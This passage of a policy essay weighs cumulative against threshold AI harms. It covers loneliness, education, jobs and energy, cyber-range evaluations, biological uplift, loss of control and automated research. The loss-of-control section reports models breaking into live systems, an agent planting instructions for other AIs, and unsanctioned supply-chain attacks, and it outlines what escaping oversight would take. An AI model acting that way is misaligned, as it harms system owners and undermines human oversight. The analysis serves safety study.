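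These experiments added a few minutes of conversation to people's days. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, instead took AI away from people who already relied on it. They paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either one day or 14 days, and blocked more than 30 services with a browser extension. Most of these people used AI for practical tasks, and only 3.2% of their conversations were about relationships or personal reflection.

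Over the two weeks, the 14-day group's loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations relative to the one-day group, which would move a person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. The 14-day group also saw more people in person, and the gap in time spent socialising widened over that time. Some said they had asked family or colleagues things they would normally have asked a chatbot. Time spent working, mood and general wellbeing did not change significantly.

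Two weeks after the experiment ended, the 14-day group was still less lonely than the other group, by 0.16 standard deviations. They also reported using AI less, so the lasting improvement might come from a changed habit, though the ChatGPT records that some of them shared showed no significant difference in use.

This is the best evidence that the harm fades when use falls, but it has weaknesses. By the end of the main study, 14% of the 14-day group had dropped out, compared with 26% of the one-day group. Participants knew which group they were in, and those who abstained for 14 days received $80, while those who abstained for one day received less than $6. Zhao and colleagues recruited only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which excludes anyone who values it more than that. Some of the researchers also worked on the Character.AI study, so the two studies are not fully independent.

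The amount of time people spent on AI each day made no difference to how much they benefited from stopping, but people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer benefited more. If AI caused this difference, the harm seems to build up, with years of use mattering more than recent daily use. However, account age was not randomly assigned, and early adopters may differ from other people in ways unrelated to AI.

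*The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), another observational study, found that people who used chatbots more intensively overall reported higher wellbeing, while those who used them for companionship reported lower wellbeing.

### Learning

Walker, Fesler and colleagues reviewed the evidence on AI in schools and universities for Stanford's AI Hub for Education in November 2026. They found that 52 of the 1,686 papers in their repository, about 3%, could give strong evidence of cause and effect. For the latest update they started with 868 new papers, of which 201 were randomised trials or close substitutes. After software screened these, researchers read 97 and accepted 32.

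Students can use AI for learning support, such as having a chatbot explain a concept, or to produce work, such as having it write the essay. Neither use consistently helps, but producing work looks worse. Barcaui (2025) found that Brazilian undergraduates who used AI finished a presentation faster but did worse on a surprise test. Contractor and Reyes (2026) found that American students who mainly used AI to draft essays wrote better ones, but the advantage vanished when they next wrote without it.

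Rismanchian and colleagues (2026) came closest to measuring ordinary use, by studying a maths platform before and after ChatGPT's release. Some practice problems were text that students could paste into a chatbot, while others relied on graphs that were harder to enter. After the release, students spent less time on the text problems than on the graph problems, and they also did worse on text problems in supervised tests, where cheating was harder. Students and teachers could not have seen this pattern in one evening's homework.

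Three randomised trials reported in 2026 tested AI tutors:

- Google DeepMind (2026), in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone*, found that eight weeks of teacher-led use of its Gemini tutor raised maths scores by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a year of typical progress. Stronger students gained most.
- Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Pupils using the Khan Academy learning site with an AI tutor made small gains, much like those of pupils using it without one. They seldom opened the tutor.
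- Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring*, covered 30 instructors at a US university. Access to a tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations when they compared sections of the same course.

The Sierra Leone result is equivalent to moving an average student from the 50th percentile to the 60th, and the university result is equivalent to moving one down to the 36th. Google was testing its own product, but the Sierra Leone gain is large enough to be hard to dismiss. The trials differed in tool, age group, country and teaching method, so nobody can attribute the difference in results to how much students used AI. The Tennessee trial provides little evidence about heavy use because no students in it used AI heavily.

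Lost learning could well accumulate. A pupil who never practises fractions will struggle with algebra, and stopping AI use at 15 won't restore what the pupil missed at 12. However, Walker and colleagues found no evidence either way on lasting effects. Some studies showed gains that lasted three days to a week, which is a short time in an education.

Research on the benefits of AI in education has its own problems. Barshay (2026), in *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings*, reported on an audit of meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. All 39 were favourable, and the auditors found serious flaws in them that reviewers had missed. Walker and colleagues' stricter screening makes their mixed findings more believable. They also found that AI can save teachers time on lesson planning without making the plans worse, which is a benefit even if test scores stay the same.

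### Writing, ideas and polluted information

When many people ask the same few models for ideas, they tend to get similar ones. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories. Some worked alone, some could get one idea from a language model, and others could get up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories by writers with access to AI ideas as more creative and enjoyable, and the weakest writers improved most. Stories by writers with access to one AI idea were also about 11% more similar to one another than stories by people who worked alone.

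This is probably the clearest case of accumulative harm in AI, because every writer is better off but the collection is worse. Someone reading a single story would notice only the improvement, and would have to compare all the stories to see the loss.

The harm may also outlast the use that caused it. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *When ChatGPT is Gone*, ran a week-long experiment with 61 college students and tested them again a month later. Students with ChatGPT did better on creative tasks while they had it. Once they lost it, their performance returned to its earlier level, but their ideas remained more alike. If that held up in larger groups, the benefit would have a high d and the harm a low one. A single experiment this small is weak evidence, though.

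Machine-written text is already common. Kobak and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, searched more than 15 million biomedical abstracts for words, such as "delves", whose use jumped after ChatGPT's release. They estimated that people had used a language model on at least 13.5% of the abstracts from 2024. The search-marketing firm Graphite, in *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans* (2025), ran detection software on 65,000 English-language web articles and classed roughly half of the new ones as AI-generated by late 2024. The share had stopped rising by then. Graphite also found that people had written 86% of the articles ranking in Google's search results, so readers saw far less AI-generated text than its volume suggests.

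Both figures measure how much text machines produce or polish, not how much of it is false. They include harmless uses, such as a scientist tidying her English with a chatbot. A regulator would want a reliable count of convincing falsehoods in circulation, but nobody seems to have one. Detection software also makes mistakes and may miss text that someone has edited.

LawAI lists the erosion of trust in information among the slow harms, along with a side effect called the liar's dividend. Once people expect fakes, a politician caught on a genuine recording can dismiss it as fake. This growing habit of disbelief may be harder to notice than a single deepfake.

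AI output can also degrade the data used to train later models. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) found that when successive models were trained on the output of earlier ones, quality decayed and rare material disappeared first. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) found that this collapse occurs when synthetic text replaces human text, but that quality stays stable when synthetic text is added to the original human text. Losing or burying that human text would therefore matter more than the volume of new machine text.

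### Jobs

Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, as Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, while American employers lay off well over a million people a month for all reasons. The count depends on what companies choose to announce. An employer might blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, since that sounds better to investors than weak sales. Another might stop hiring because of AI, which would not appear in the count.

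Payroll data can pick up some of that missing hiring. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records from ADP, the largest US payroll company, and found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones since late 2022. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found almost no change in earnings or hours through 2024, ruling out average effects larger than 1%. The two results are compatible if the losses fall on people who were never hired, because a survey of current workers leaves them out. Both studies cover AI systems far weaker than those of late 2026.

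The benefits are easier to measure. In *Experimental evidence on the productivity effects of generative artificial intelligence*, Noy and Zhang (2023) gave 453 professionals short writing tasks. Those with ChatGPT took 40% less time and produced work that graders rated 18% higher. Goldman estimates that construction work connected to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend, which is more than the total count of AI layoffs. But a dismissed copywriter is unlikely to become an electrician, and construction jobs end when the buildings are finished.

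Job losses fit the definition of a cumulative hazard less well than loneliness or sameness do, because they depend on how capable AI systems are as well as how much people use them. They are relevant to the longer-term worry about gradual disempowerment, but counting layoffs can't show whether people are losing influence.

### Electricity and carbon

*Energy and AI* (International Energy Agency, 2025) estimates that the world's data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the global total, and projects about 945 terawatt-hours by 2030. These figures overstate AI's electricity use because they include other data-centre work such as video streaming and email. They also don't measure harm directly, since a terawatt-hour from a coal plant produces far more carbon dioxide than one from a wind farm.

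Google reported in 2025 that the median text prompt to its Gemini apps used 0.24 watt-hours, about as much as a television uses in nine seconds. A billion such prompts a day would use about 88 gigawatt-hours a year, or 0.02% of the data-centre total. That figure leaves out training, video generation and AI agents that work for hours on one task, so it greatly underestimates AI's electricity use.

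Electricity demand falls as soon as people switch the servers off, but the carbon dioxide from generating that electricity stays in the atmosphere. Existing climate rules apply to these emissions whatever people used the electricity for. Where a binding limit covers a power grid's emissions, extra demand from data centres pushes up the price of permits and forces somebody else to emit less. Elsewhere, the extra demand adds to the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere.

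## Which AI dangers appear only above a certain capability?

Rules that depend on capability make sense only for dangers that wait for a capability. Three tests separate these from harms that build up with use:

1. Systems below a certain level do little or no harm of the kind in question.
2. Harm rises steeply once a system reaches that level.
3. The damage is too severe to correct afterwards.

The third test, severity, excludes many sudden changes. In February 1996 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat IBM's computer Deep Blue, and in May 1997 an improved Deep Blue beat him. Chess computers crossed a clear threshold that year, but nobody needed protection from them. Severity also determines whether a government can wait for harm to occur before it regulates. It can wait if the damage is repairable, because courts can make the responsible company pay and lawmakers can learn from the case,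 but it can't wait for a pandemic.

People who worry about advanced AI mostly have four dangers in mind: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and AI that automates AI research.

### Cyberattacks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measures hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks where a model starts with limited access and must gain full control. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, taking over the whole network in three of its ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

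The Last Ones was an easy target, with weak security, no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. It uses many standard defensive practices, and its builders did not deliberately leave a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes what happened when three OpenAI models attacked it, and *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the times and costs.

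| Model | Range | Full takeovers | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had never seen a model do in its ranges. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to withstand models for much longer.

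Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that three conditions made the test easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. The missing safeguards matter least, because safeguards would not stop someone who stole the model or found a way round its refusals. The missing security team matters more, because defenders would have 15 hours to notice an intruder who spent that long on their network.

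A jump from no successes to all successes on a single range can look like a threshold even when the improvement behind it is large but ordinary, because the range records only whether a model got through. The security company Irregular tested two of the same models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, on FrontierCyber, a wider spread of challenges that involve finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate rose from 14% for Sol to 63% for Astra on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved an elite challenge.

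Developers have set formal thresholds for this danger. OpenAI calls a model's cyber capability "Critical" if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached this level. AISI says its results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models have reached it.

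Outside the laboratory, the danger seems to be growing more gradually in 2026. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in attacks that use AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers take software built for authorised security testing and run it on cheap open models, or on commercial ones accessed through illegal resellers. These tools work faster and search more thoroughly than people, but they make a lot of noise, so they are easy to detect. The NCSC had not seen the attacks exploit any new weaknesses and said that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly all of them.

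This is a cumulative hazard because more attempts hit the same old flaws, and no single attempt depends on a highly capable system. The world's software contains a stock of unpatched flaws, which grows when programmers write bad code and shrinks when they fix it. AI now helps them fix it faster. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, points out that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, patched more than a thousand flaws in one month. A British government pilot that used frontier models to inspect live official systems found hundreds of possible weaknesses. AISI found a flaw in its own cloud system that would have let an attacker impersonate other users.

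Officials disagree somewhat about whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. In its annual report, the NCSC expects defenders to keep the structural advantage, because they own the network and can change it. Its chief technology officer for architecture, Dave Chismon, argued in September that attackers can use AI more freely for now, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). Both can be right if defenders take longer to organise. The NCSC has described both threshold and cumulative hazards. In December it published a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), while in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) it expects AI to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of attacks without changing attackers' goals.

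A dangerous ability also spreads after the first model acquires it. In 2025, models that anyone can download trailed the most capable models in cyber ability by 6 to 10 months, and AISI later measured smaller gaps. Testers were working with GPT-6 Astra by September 2026, so a 10-month lag would make a similar ability available to anyone by about July 2027. AISI warns that the earlier lag doesn't show whether open models will make the same jumps in ability that the leading models made most recently.

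### Does capability jump or climb?

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. For example, smaller versions of the language model GPT-3 scored close to zero on simple arithmetic, but the version with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) did much better.

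*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) attributed the jump to the scoring method. The usual score gave a model no credit unless every digit of its answer was right. With credit for nearly correct answers, the same models improved smoothly with size. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the supposedly emergent abilities appeared under just two strict scoring rules. Jason Wei, who led the 2022 paper, answered that a nearly correct sum is of no use to someone adding two numbers.

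Schaeffer and colleagues showed that a regulator with a finer measure could see an ability coming, but Wei's reply also applies to harm, because an attacker who nearly gets into a hospital's network still has no access.

The evaluation group METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long people take to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. In January, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled about every 197 days over the whole record, and every 131 days since 2023. One forecaster guessed that the best model at the end of the year would have a horizon of 24 hours. Within months, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that METR added much longer and more open-ended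 tasks in November, and that the exponential trend continued on tasks that a computer can check.

The time horizon is less exact than it looks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases, and part of the curve may be steep for this reason. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied METR's assumptions about human completion times. The doubling time moved by less than 10%, but an error in those times as large as the usual difference between people could shift any model's horizon by a factor of 2.3. The growth rate is therefore more certain than the horizon of any given model, which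 is a problem for a regulator who wants to write "no model above 40 hours" into a rule.

The other measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index from the research group Epoch AI, combines many tests into one score. The top score rose only 4 points in 15 months, from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 130 in June 2024, although GPT-4's score is uncertain by several points. It then rose 12 points in six months, to 142 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. Epoch links the faster pace to models trained to reason step by step. By November 2025 the top score was 154. Anthropic's own version of the index has grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before.

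Cyber ability has followed a similar course. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task that models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised this to every 4.7 months, and newer models then beat the revised trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At the first rate, task length grows about 3-fold in a year, and at the second, about 6-fold. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI believes that hacking ability is increasingly a by-product of general gains in programming and autonomy. If so, a company's models could cross the threshold even if it doesn't train them to hack.

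### How a smooth climb becomes a steep outcome

Most serious attacks are long chains of steps, so small differences in how reliably a model completes each step compound. If a model completes each step with probability p, and one failure ends the attempt, its chance of completing n steps is p^n. The table gives the chance of success for a 20-step task, the same task with two tries at each step, and a 40-step task.

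| Reliability per step | 20 steps | 20 steps, with one retry at each | 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 44% | 0.01% |
| 90% | 12% | 82% | 1.5% |
| 95% | 36% | 95% | 13% |
| 99% | 82% | 99.8% | 67% |

Between the first row and the last, the model's reliability on each step rises by about a quarter, while its chance of finishing the 20-step task rises about 70-fold. Testing single steps would therefore show steady improvement that tests of whole attacks would almost entirely miss until the model was already dangerous.

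The retry column may matter even more for modern AI agents, which notice their mistakes and try something else. A model that fails one step in five becomes a serious threat if it gets a second try at each step. An attacker can also restart the whole chain. If each attempt has a 12% chance of success, ten independent attempts give a 73% chance of at least one success, by the earlier formula for repeated risks.

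AISI's April result roughly fits this. If all 32 steps of The Last Ones were equally hard, Claude Mythos Preview's three successes in ten attempts would imply a reliability of about 96% per step. A model with 90% reliability would finish about 3% of the time, so it would probably fail all ten attempts. Real steps are not equally hard, however. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average across the ten attempts, so its seven failures averaged about 18. That is more than equally hard steps would predict, which suggests that a few difficult steps caused most of the failures.

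Defences affect the same calculation. Dividing a network into more sections adds steps, and an alarm that locks the intruder out prevents retries. At 95% reliability per step, going from 20 steps to 40 cuts the attacker's chance of success from 36% to 13%. A better model can bring it back to 36% by raising its reliability to about 97.5%. Attackers and defenders can therefore both move the threshold, so a model's results on an undefended test range are weak evidence of whether it could break into a bank.

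### Biological weapons

Of the dangers from AI, a contagious pathogen is the most like nuclear material. If each infected person infects two others, one case becomes about a million after 20 rounds of infection. If each infects fewer than one other on average, the outbreak dies out. One attacker who succeeds once could therefore kill millions of people, and no software patch could undo the harm.

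Past attackers have struggled to get that far. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, and in 1993 it sprayed anthrax bacteria over part of Tokyo. No one is known to have died, because the sect had used a harmless vaccine strain. *Aum Shinrikyo: Insights Into How Terrorists Develop Biological and Chemical Weapons* (Danzig and colleagues, 2011), which draws on interviews with former members, attributes much of the sect's failure to a lack of hands-on laboratory skill. AI could change this if it supplied that skill, so researchers have tried to measure how much it helps beginners.

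Early trials found little evidence that AI helps people create biological threats. In 2024 OpenAI gave 100 biologists and biology students tasks related to creating one. Half could use GPT-4 as well as the internet, and their answers were slightly more accurate than those of the half with only the internet, but the difference was too small to rule out chance.

The results of later trials differed depending on whether people worked at a computer or in a laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices had up to 13 hours to solve biology problems on a computer. Those with language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. On three of the four tests that had expert scores, novices with models also beat experts who had only the internet. Most participants said the models' safeguards gave them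 little trouble.

In the summer of 2025, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, had 153 novices attempt tasks in a physical laboratory that modelled the work needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. Of the people with language models, 5.2% completed the whole workflow, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet, or about four people against five. The group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, including growing cells, where 69% succeeded against 55%. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical one, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, a decline in performance, to 2.62.

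Completing the workflow required success at several consecutive steps, so a modest gain at each would have shown up only in a much larger trial. Hong and colleagues' result makes a large effect from mid-2025 models unlikely but leaves a moderate one possible. It doesn't settle the question for late-2026 models. A model that can watch a beginner through a camera and correct each mistake would give a different kind of help from one that answers typed questions.

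AI has already outscored experts on tests of knowledge alone. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) asks practical questions about laboratory problems whose answers are hard to look up. Virologists averaged 22% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 44%.

Developers have acted before the evidence was conclusive. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its stricter ASL-3 safeguards, designed mainly against biological and similar weapons. The company had not determined that the model needed them but said it could no longer rule that out. In Anthropic's trial, people who used the model to plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored about 2.5 times as high as people without it. OpenAI, also as a precaution, applied its "High" rating for biology to ChatGPT Agent in July 2025 and to the reasoning version of GPT-5 in August. These companies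 are judging their own products, but a stricter rating makes more work for them and loses them customers, so they have little reason to exaggerate the danger.

Biological defences are slower than digital ones. A software company can release a patch within a day, while regulators authorised the first COVID-19 vaccines about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. A society can still raise the capability threshold beforehand, for example by requiring companies that make DNA to order to check their customers and the sequences they request.

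### Loss of control

People lose control of an AI system when they can no longer correct it or shut it down. This requires that the system is able to evade its operators, tends to act against their wishes, and has an opportunity to do so. Unlike cyberattacks and biological weapons, loss of control doesn't require a malicious person.

Several incidents in 2026 bear on these conditions. Martin reported that in security tests that summer, models built by Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI got into live external systems, usually by basic means such as reusing exposed login details. CyberScoop reported a separate incident at AISI, in which an agent planted instructions where it reasoned that other AI systems might follow them. AISI said this was not an escape, because its staff had deliberately allowed internet access and disabled the developers' filters.

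Testers had asked these models to hack, so an incident may reflect a model pursuing its assigned goal too aggressively more than pursuing a goal of its own. But an agent that ignores the limits of its task is hard to control whatever its motive. In AISI simulations, GPT-6 Astra also carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, tampering with software that other people install, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The same model took over Zero Energy in every completed run. At least in this family of models, the ability to get past security and the tendency to do so without permission seem to be rising together.

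Leaving a test environment is still far from loss of control. AISI's staff spotted the behaviour during a routine evaluation and have since tightened their security, so people could still notice the problem and respond. To escape control, a system would have to hide from the people looking for it, obtain computing power they couldn't cut off, and keep going when they tried to stop it. Each of these takes a chain of steps, so the arithmetic of the 20-step task applies. People could also lose control slowly, by handing over decisions until they can't take them back, but that doesn't depend on any of these abilities and belongs with gradual disempowerment.

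The incidents also show that weak containment can lower the threshold enough for an unremarkable system to reach it. A model that escapes a poorly secured test has not shown that it could escape a well-secured one. Better-secured tests would raise the ability a model needs to escape, but their security would have to keep improving as models do.

### Automated AI research

Faster research is dangerous indirectly, because it could take AI systems past the other thresholds before people can prepare. It could also speed itself up through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own more capable successors with little human input.

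METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct look inside an AI company so far. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised by a factor as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

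METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On a multiplicative scale, this would mean AI alone raised the speed to 2^0.8, or about 1.7, times the old speed. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, so outsiders cannot check the judgement. When METR included models from all developers in the measure, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times. METR suggests that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

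In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts earlier. They now expect AI that can replace all of a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. The one who expected it soonest had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

Other evidence suggests that judgement is a bottleneck. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At 80% reliability, extrapolations from benchmarks gave task lengths 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured internally, and 41 times as long as Google's. This comparison is a good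 reason to distrust extrapolated task lengths. It is a weaker reason to doubt METR's twofold figure, which comes from measured scores, though those scores also cover well-specified tasks.

A bottleneck can hide a steep rise. Suppose AI does part of the research work instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed. The speed-up is then 1 divided by the share that people still do:

| Share of the work AI does | Speed of research |
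|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 80% | 5 times |
| 95% | 20 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

Automating half the work doubles the speed, about what METR estimated. Going from 95% to 99% automated multiplies it by five. If judgement is the last 5% or so, progress could look moderate for years and then accelerate sharply when models learn to supply it. If they never do, the speed-up stays below about twentyfold, however good they become at everything else. Limited computing power and experiments that take a fixed time could also hold it back, because these figures assume that automated work is instant.

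### A verdict on each danger

The table applies the three tests. Its last column shows what else, besides a system's capability, determines how much harm follows.

| Danger | Little harm below the level? | Steep rise at the level? | Too severe to correct? | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | No, because ordinary attacks already do a lot of damage | Yes on simulated networks; not yet in reported attacks | Usually not, except for critical infrastructure | Attackers and defences, heavily |
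| Biological weapons | Yes, so far | Unproven | Yes, if the pathogen spreads between people | A few malicious people, and slow defences |
| Loss of control | Yes, so far | Plausible but unobserved | Yes, by definition | Containment and oversight; no attacker needed |
| Automated AI research | Yes | Plausible, if the last human tasks fall | Indirectly | Developers' choices; no attacker needed |

Cyberattack is both a threshold and a cumulative hazard. The threshold is the ability to take over a hardened network without human help, and OpenAI's models have done this under favourable conditions. Most damage to date has come from ordinary attacks on neglected systems, and it grows with the number of attempts and shrinks with patching. Defenders can do more against cyberattack than against any of the other dangers, because they can change the systems being attacked.

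The damage from a biological attack fits a threshold hazard, but there is little evidence that the danger rises steeply above a certain capability. Trials show that AI already gives beginners expert knowledge, but they haven't clearly shown that it gives them expert hands-on skill. A government that waits for a trial to show both could act too late, since the damage would be irreversible and a vaccine would take months. An attack would also require someone who wants to cause mass death and has the materials, so the yearly chance is low but not negligible.

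Loss of control would be a threshold hazard in the strictest sense, because a failure people could correct would not count as loss of control. The 2026 incidents show that some of what loss of control would require exists in a weak form. They don't show where the threshold lies, and it can rise or fall depending on containment.

Automated AI research is a threshold hazard only indirectly. It would do harm by bringing AI to the other thresholds too quickly, so the harm depends on how dangerous those are and on how fast society can build defences. Companies can see it coming from their own records better than outsiders can, and Anthropic's redactions show how little of those records outsiders may get to see.

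## When does a tax, a cap or a licence work best?

Many cumulative harms suit a tax better than a cap, at least until the accumulated stock comes close to a tipping point. Economists have compared taxes with caps for half a century, and their results only partly support the pairing that seems natural, with caps for cumulative hazards and licences for threshold hazards.

A tax fixes the price of doing harm but not the amount. If a government charges $50 for each ton of a pollutant, firms avoid every ton that costs them less than $50 to avoid and emit the rest, so the total depends on their costs. A cap fixes the total, and firms set the price by bidding against one another for permits. A government that knew every firm's costs could get the same result either way. If a $50 tax would leave 80 tons, a cap of 80 tons would push the price of a permit to $50.

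Governments don't know firms' costs very well. When cutting pollution costs more than they expected, a tax lets firms pollute too much, while a cap makes firms spend too much on avoiding the last few tons.

### Weitzman's formula

The economist Martin Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), worked out which of these errors costs more. His answer depends on three numbers:

- c is the slope of the marginal cost of cutting back, or how much more each further unit costs to avoid than the one before.
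- b is the slope of marginal damage, or how much more harm each further unit does than the one before.
- s² is the variance of the marginal cost, so s is the typical size of the government's error about it.

The government plans a cutback at which it expects the cost of avoiding one more unit to equal the damage prevented. It can order that cutback with a cap, or set a tax equal to the expected marginal cost. If the marginal cost turns out to be higher than expected by θ, firms still make the planned cutback under a cap, but stop θ/c units short under a tax, because each unit they skip lowers their marginal cost by c.

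Stopping short saves money. The first unit skipped would have cost θ more than the tax and the last would have cost no more than the tax, so the saving is a triangle with area θ²/(2c). Stopping short also adds damage. The harm from each skipped unit exceeds the tax by an amount that climbs from zero to bθ/c, which makes a second triangle with area bθ²/(2c²). The same two areas appear when costs are lower than expected and firms cut back too much. Averaged over all possible errors, θ² becomes s², so:

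Advantage of a tax over a cap = s²/(2c) − bs²/(2c²) = s²(c − b) / (2c²)

With s = 10 and c = 2, the cutback under the tax typically differs from the planned one by 10/2 = 5 units, which saves 25 compared with the cap. If marginal damage rises gently, with b = 0.5, the extra damage is 6.25, so the tax is better by 18.75. If it rises steeply, with b = 8, the extra damage is 100, so the cap is better by 75. The two are equally good when b = c.

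The government's uncertainty about the damage usually doesn't affect the choice between a tax and a cap. Firms respond to the tax and their own costs, so a mistake about damage does equal harm under either rule. But if high costs and high damage tend to occur together, firms under a tax would cut back least when the damage was greatest, which favours a cap.

Marginal damage rises steeply close to a tipping point. Weitzman gives the example of an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of aircraft. Offering a price per flight would be an efficient way to find the cheapest planes, but too few might turn up, so it is better to order the right number. He also points out that the loss from choosing a tax over a cap grows without limit as marginal damage gets steeper or marginal cost gets flatter, whereas a cap can only do much worse than a tax when both slopes are small. Planners who don't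 know either slope therefore have some reason to choose the cap.

For AI, the size of c may matter as much as that of b. Suppose spammers earn about the same from every machine-written page. A tax slightly below that amount would change almost nothing, and a tax slightly above it would wipe out the trade. Such an industry has a very small c. With b still at a gentle 0.5 but c at 0.25, the tax typically misses by 40 units and the cap does better by 200.

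The case for a tax is stronger when firms have different costs, because those that can cut back cheaply cut back more. Suppose the industry has slopes c = 2 and b = 8 but consists of ten firms, each with an independent error of size 10. A tax then beats fixed quotas for each firm by 15. If the firms can trade their quotas, they also find the cheapest cutbacks, and the cap beats the tax by 7.5. Weitzman notes that a tradable total reduces the problem to a single cost curve, so the better choice again depends on comparing the slopes.

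### Why a stock often favours a tax

Weitzman's formula covers harm from a single year's output. Newell and Pizer (2000), in *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty*, extended it to pollutants that build up. An error in this year's emissions stays in the stock and does harm in later years as well, so they multiply b by a persistence factor:

Persistence = (1 + r) / [(1 + r) − (1 + g)(1 − d)²]

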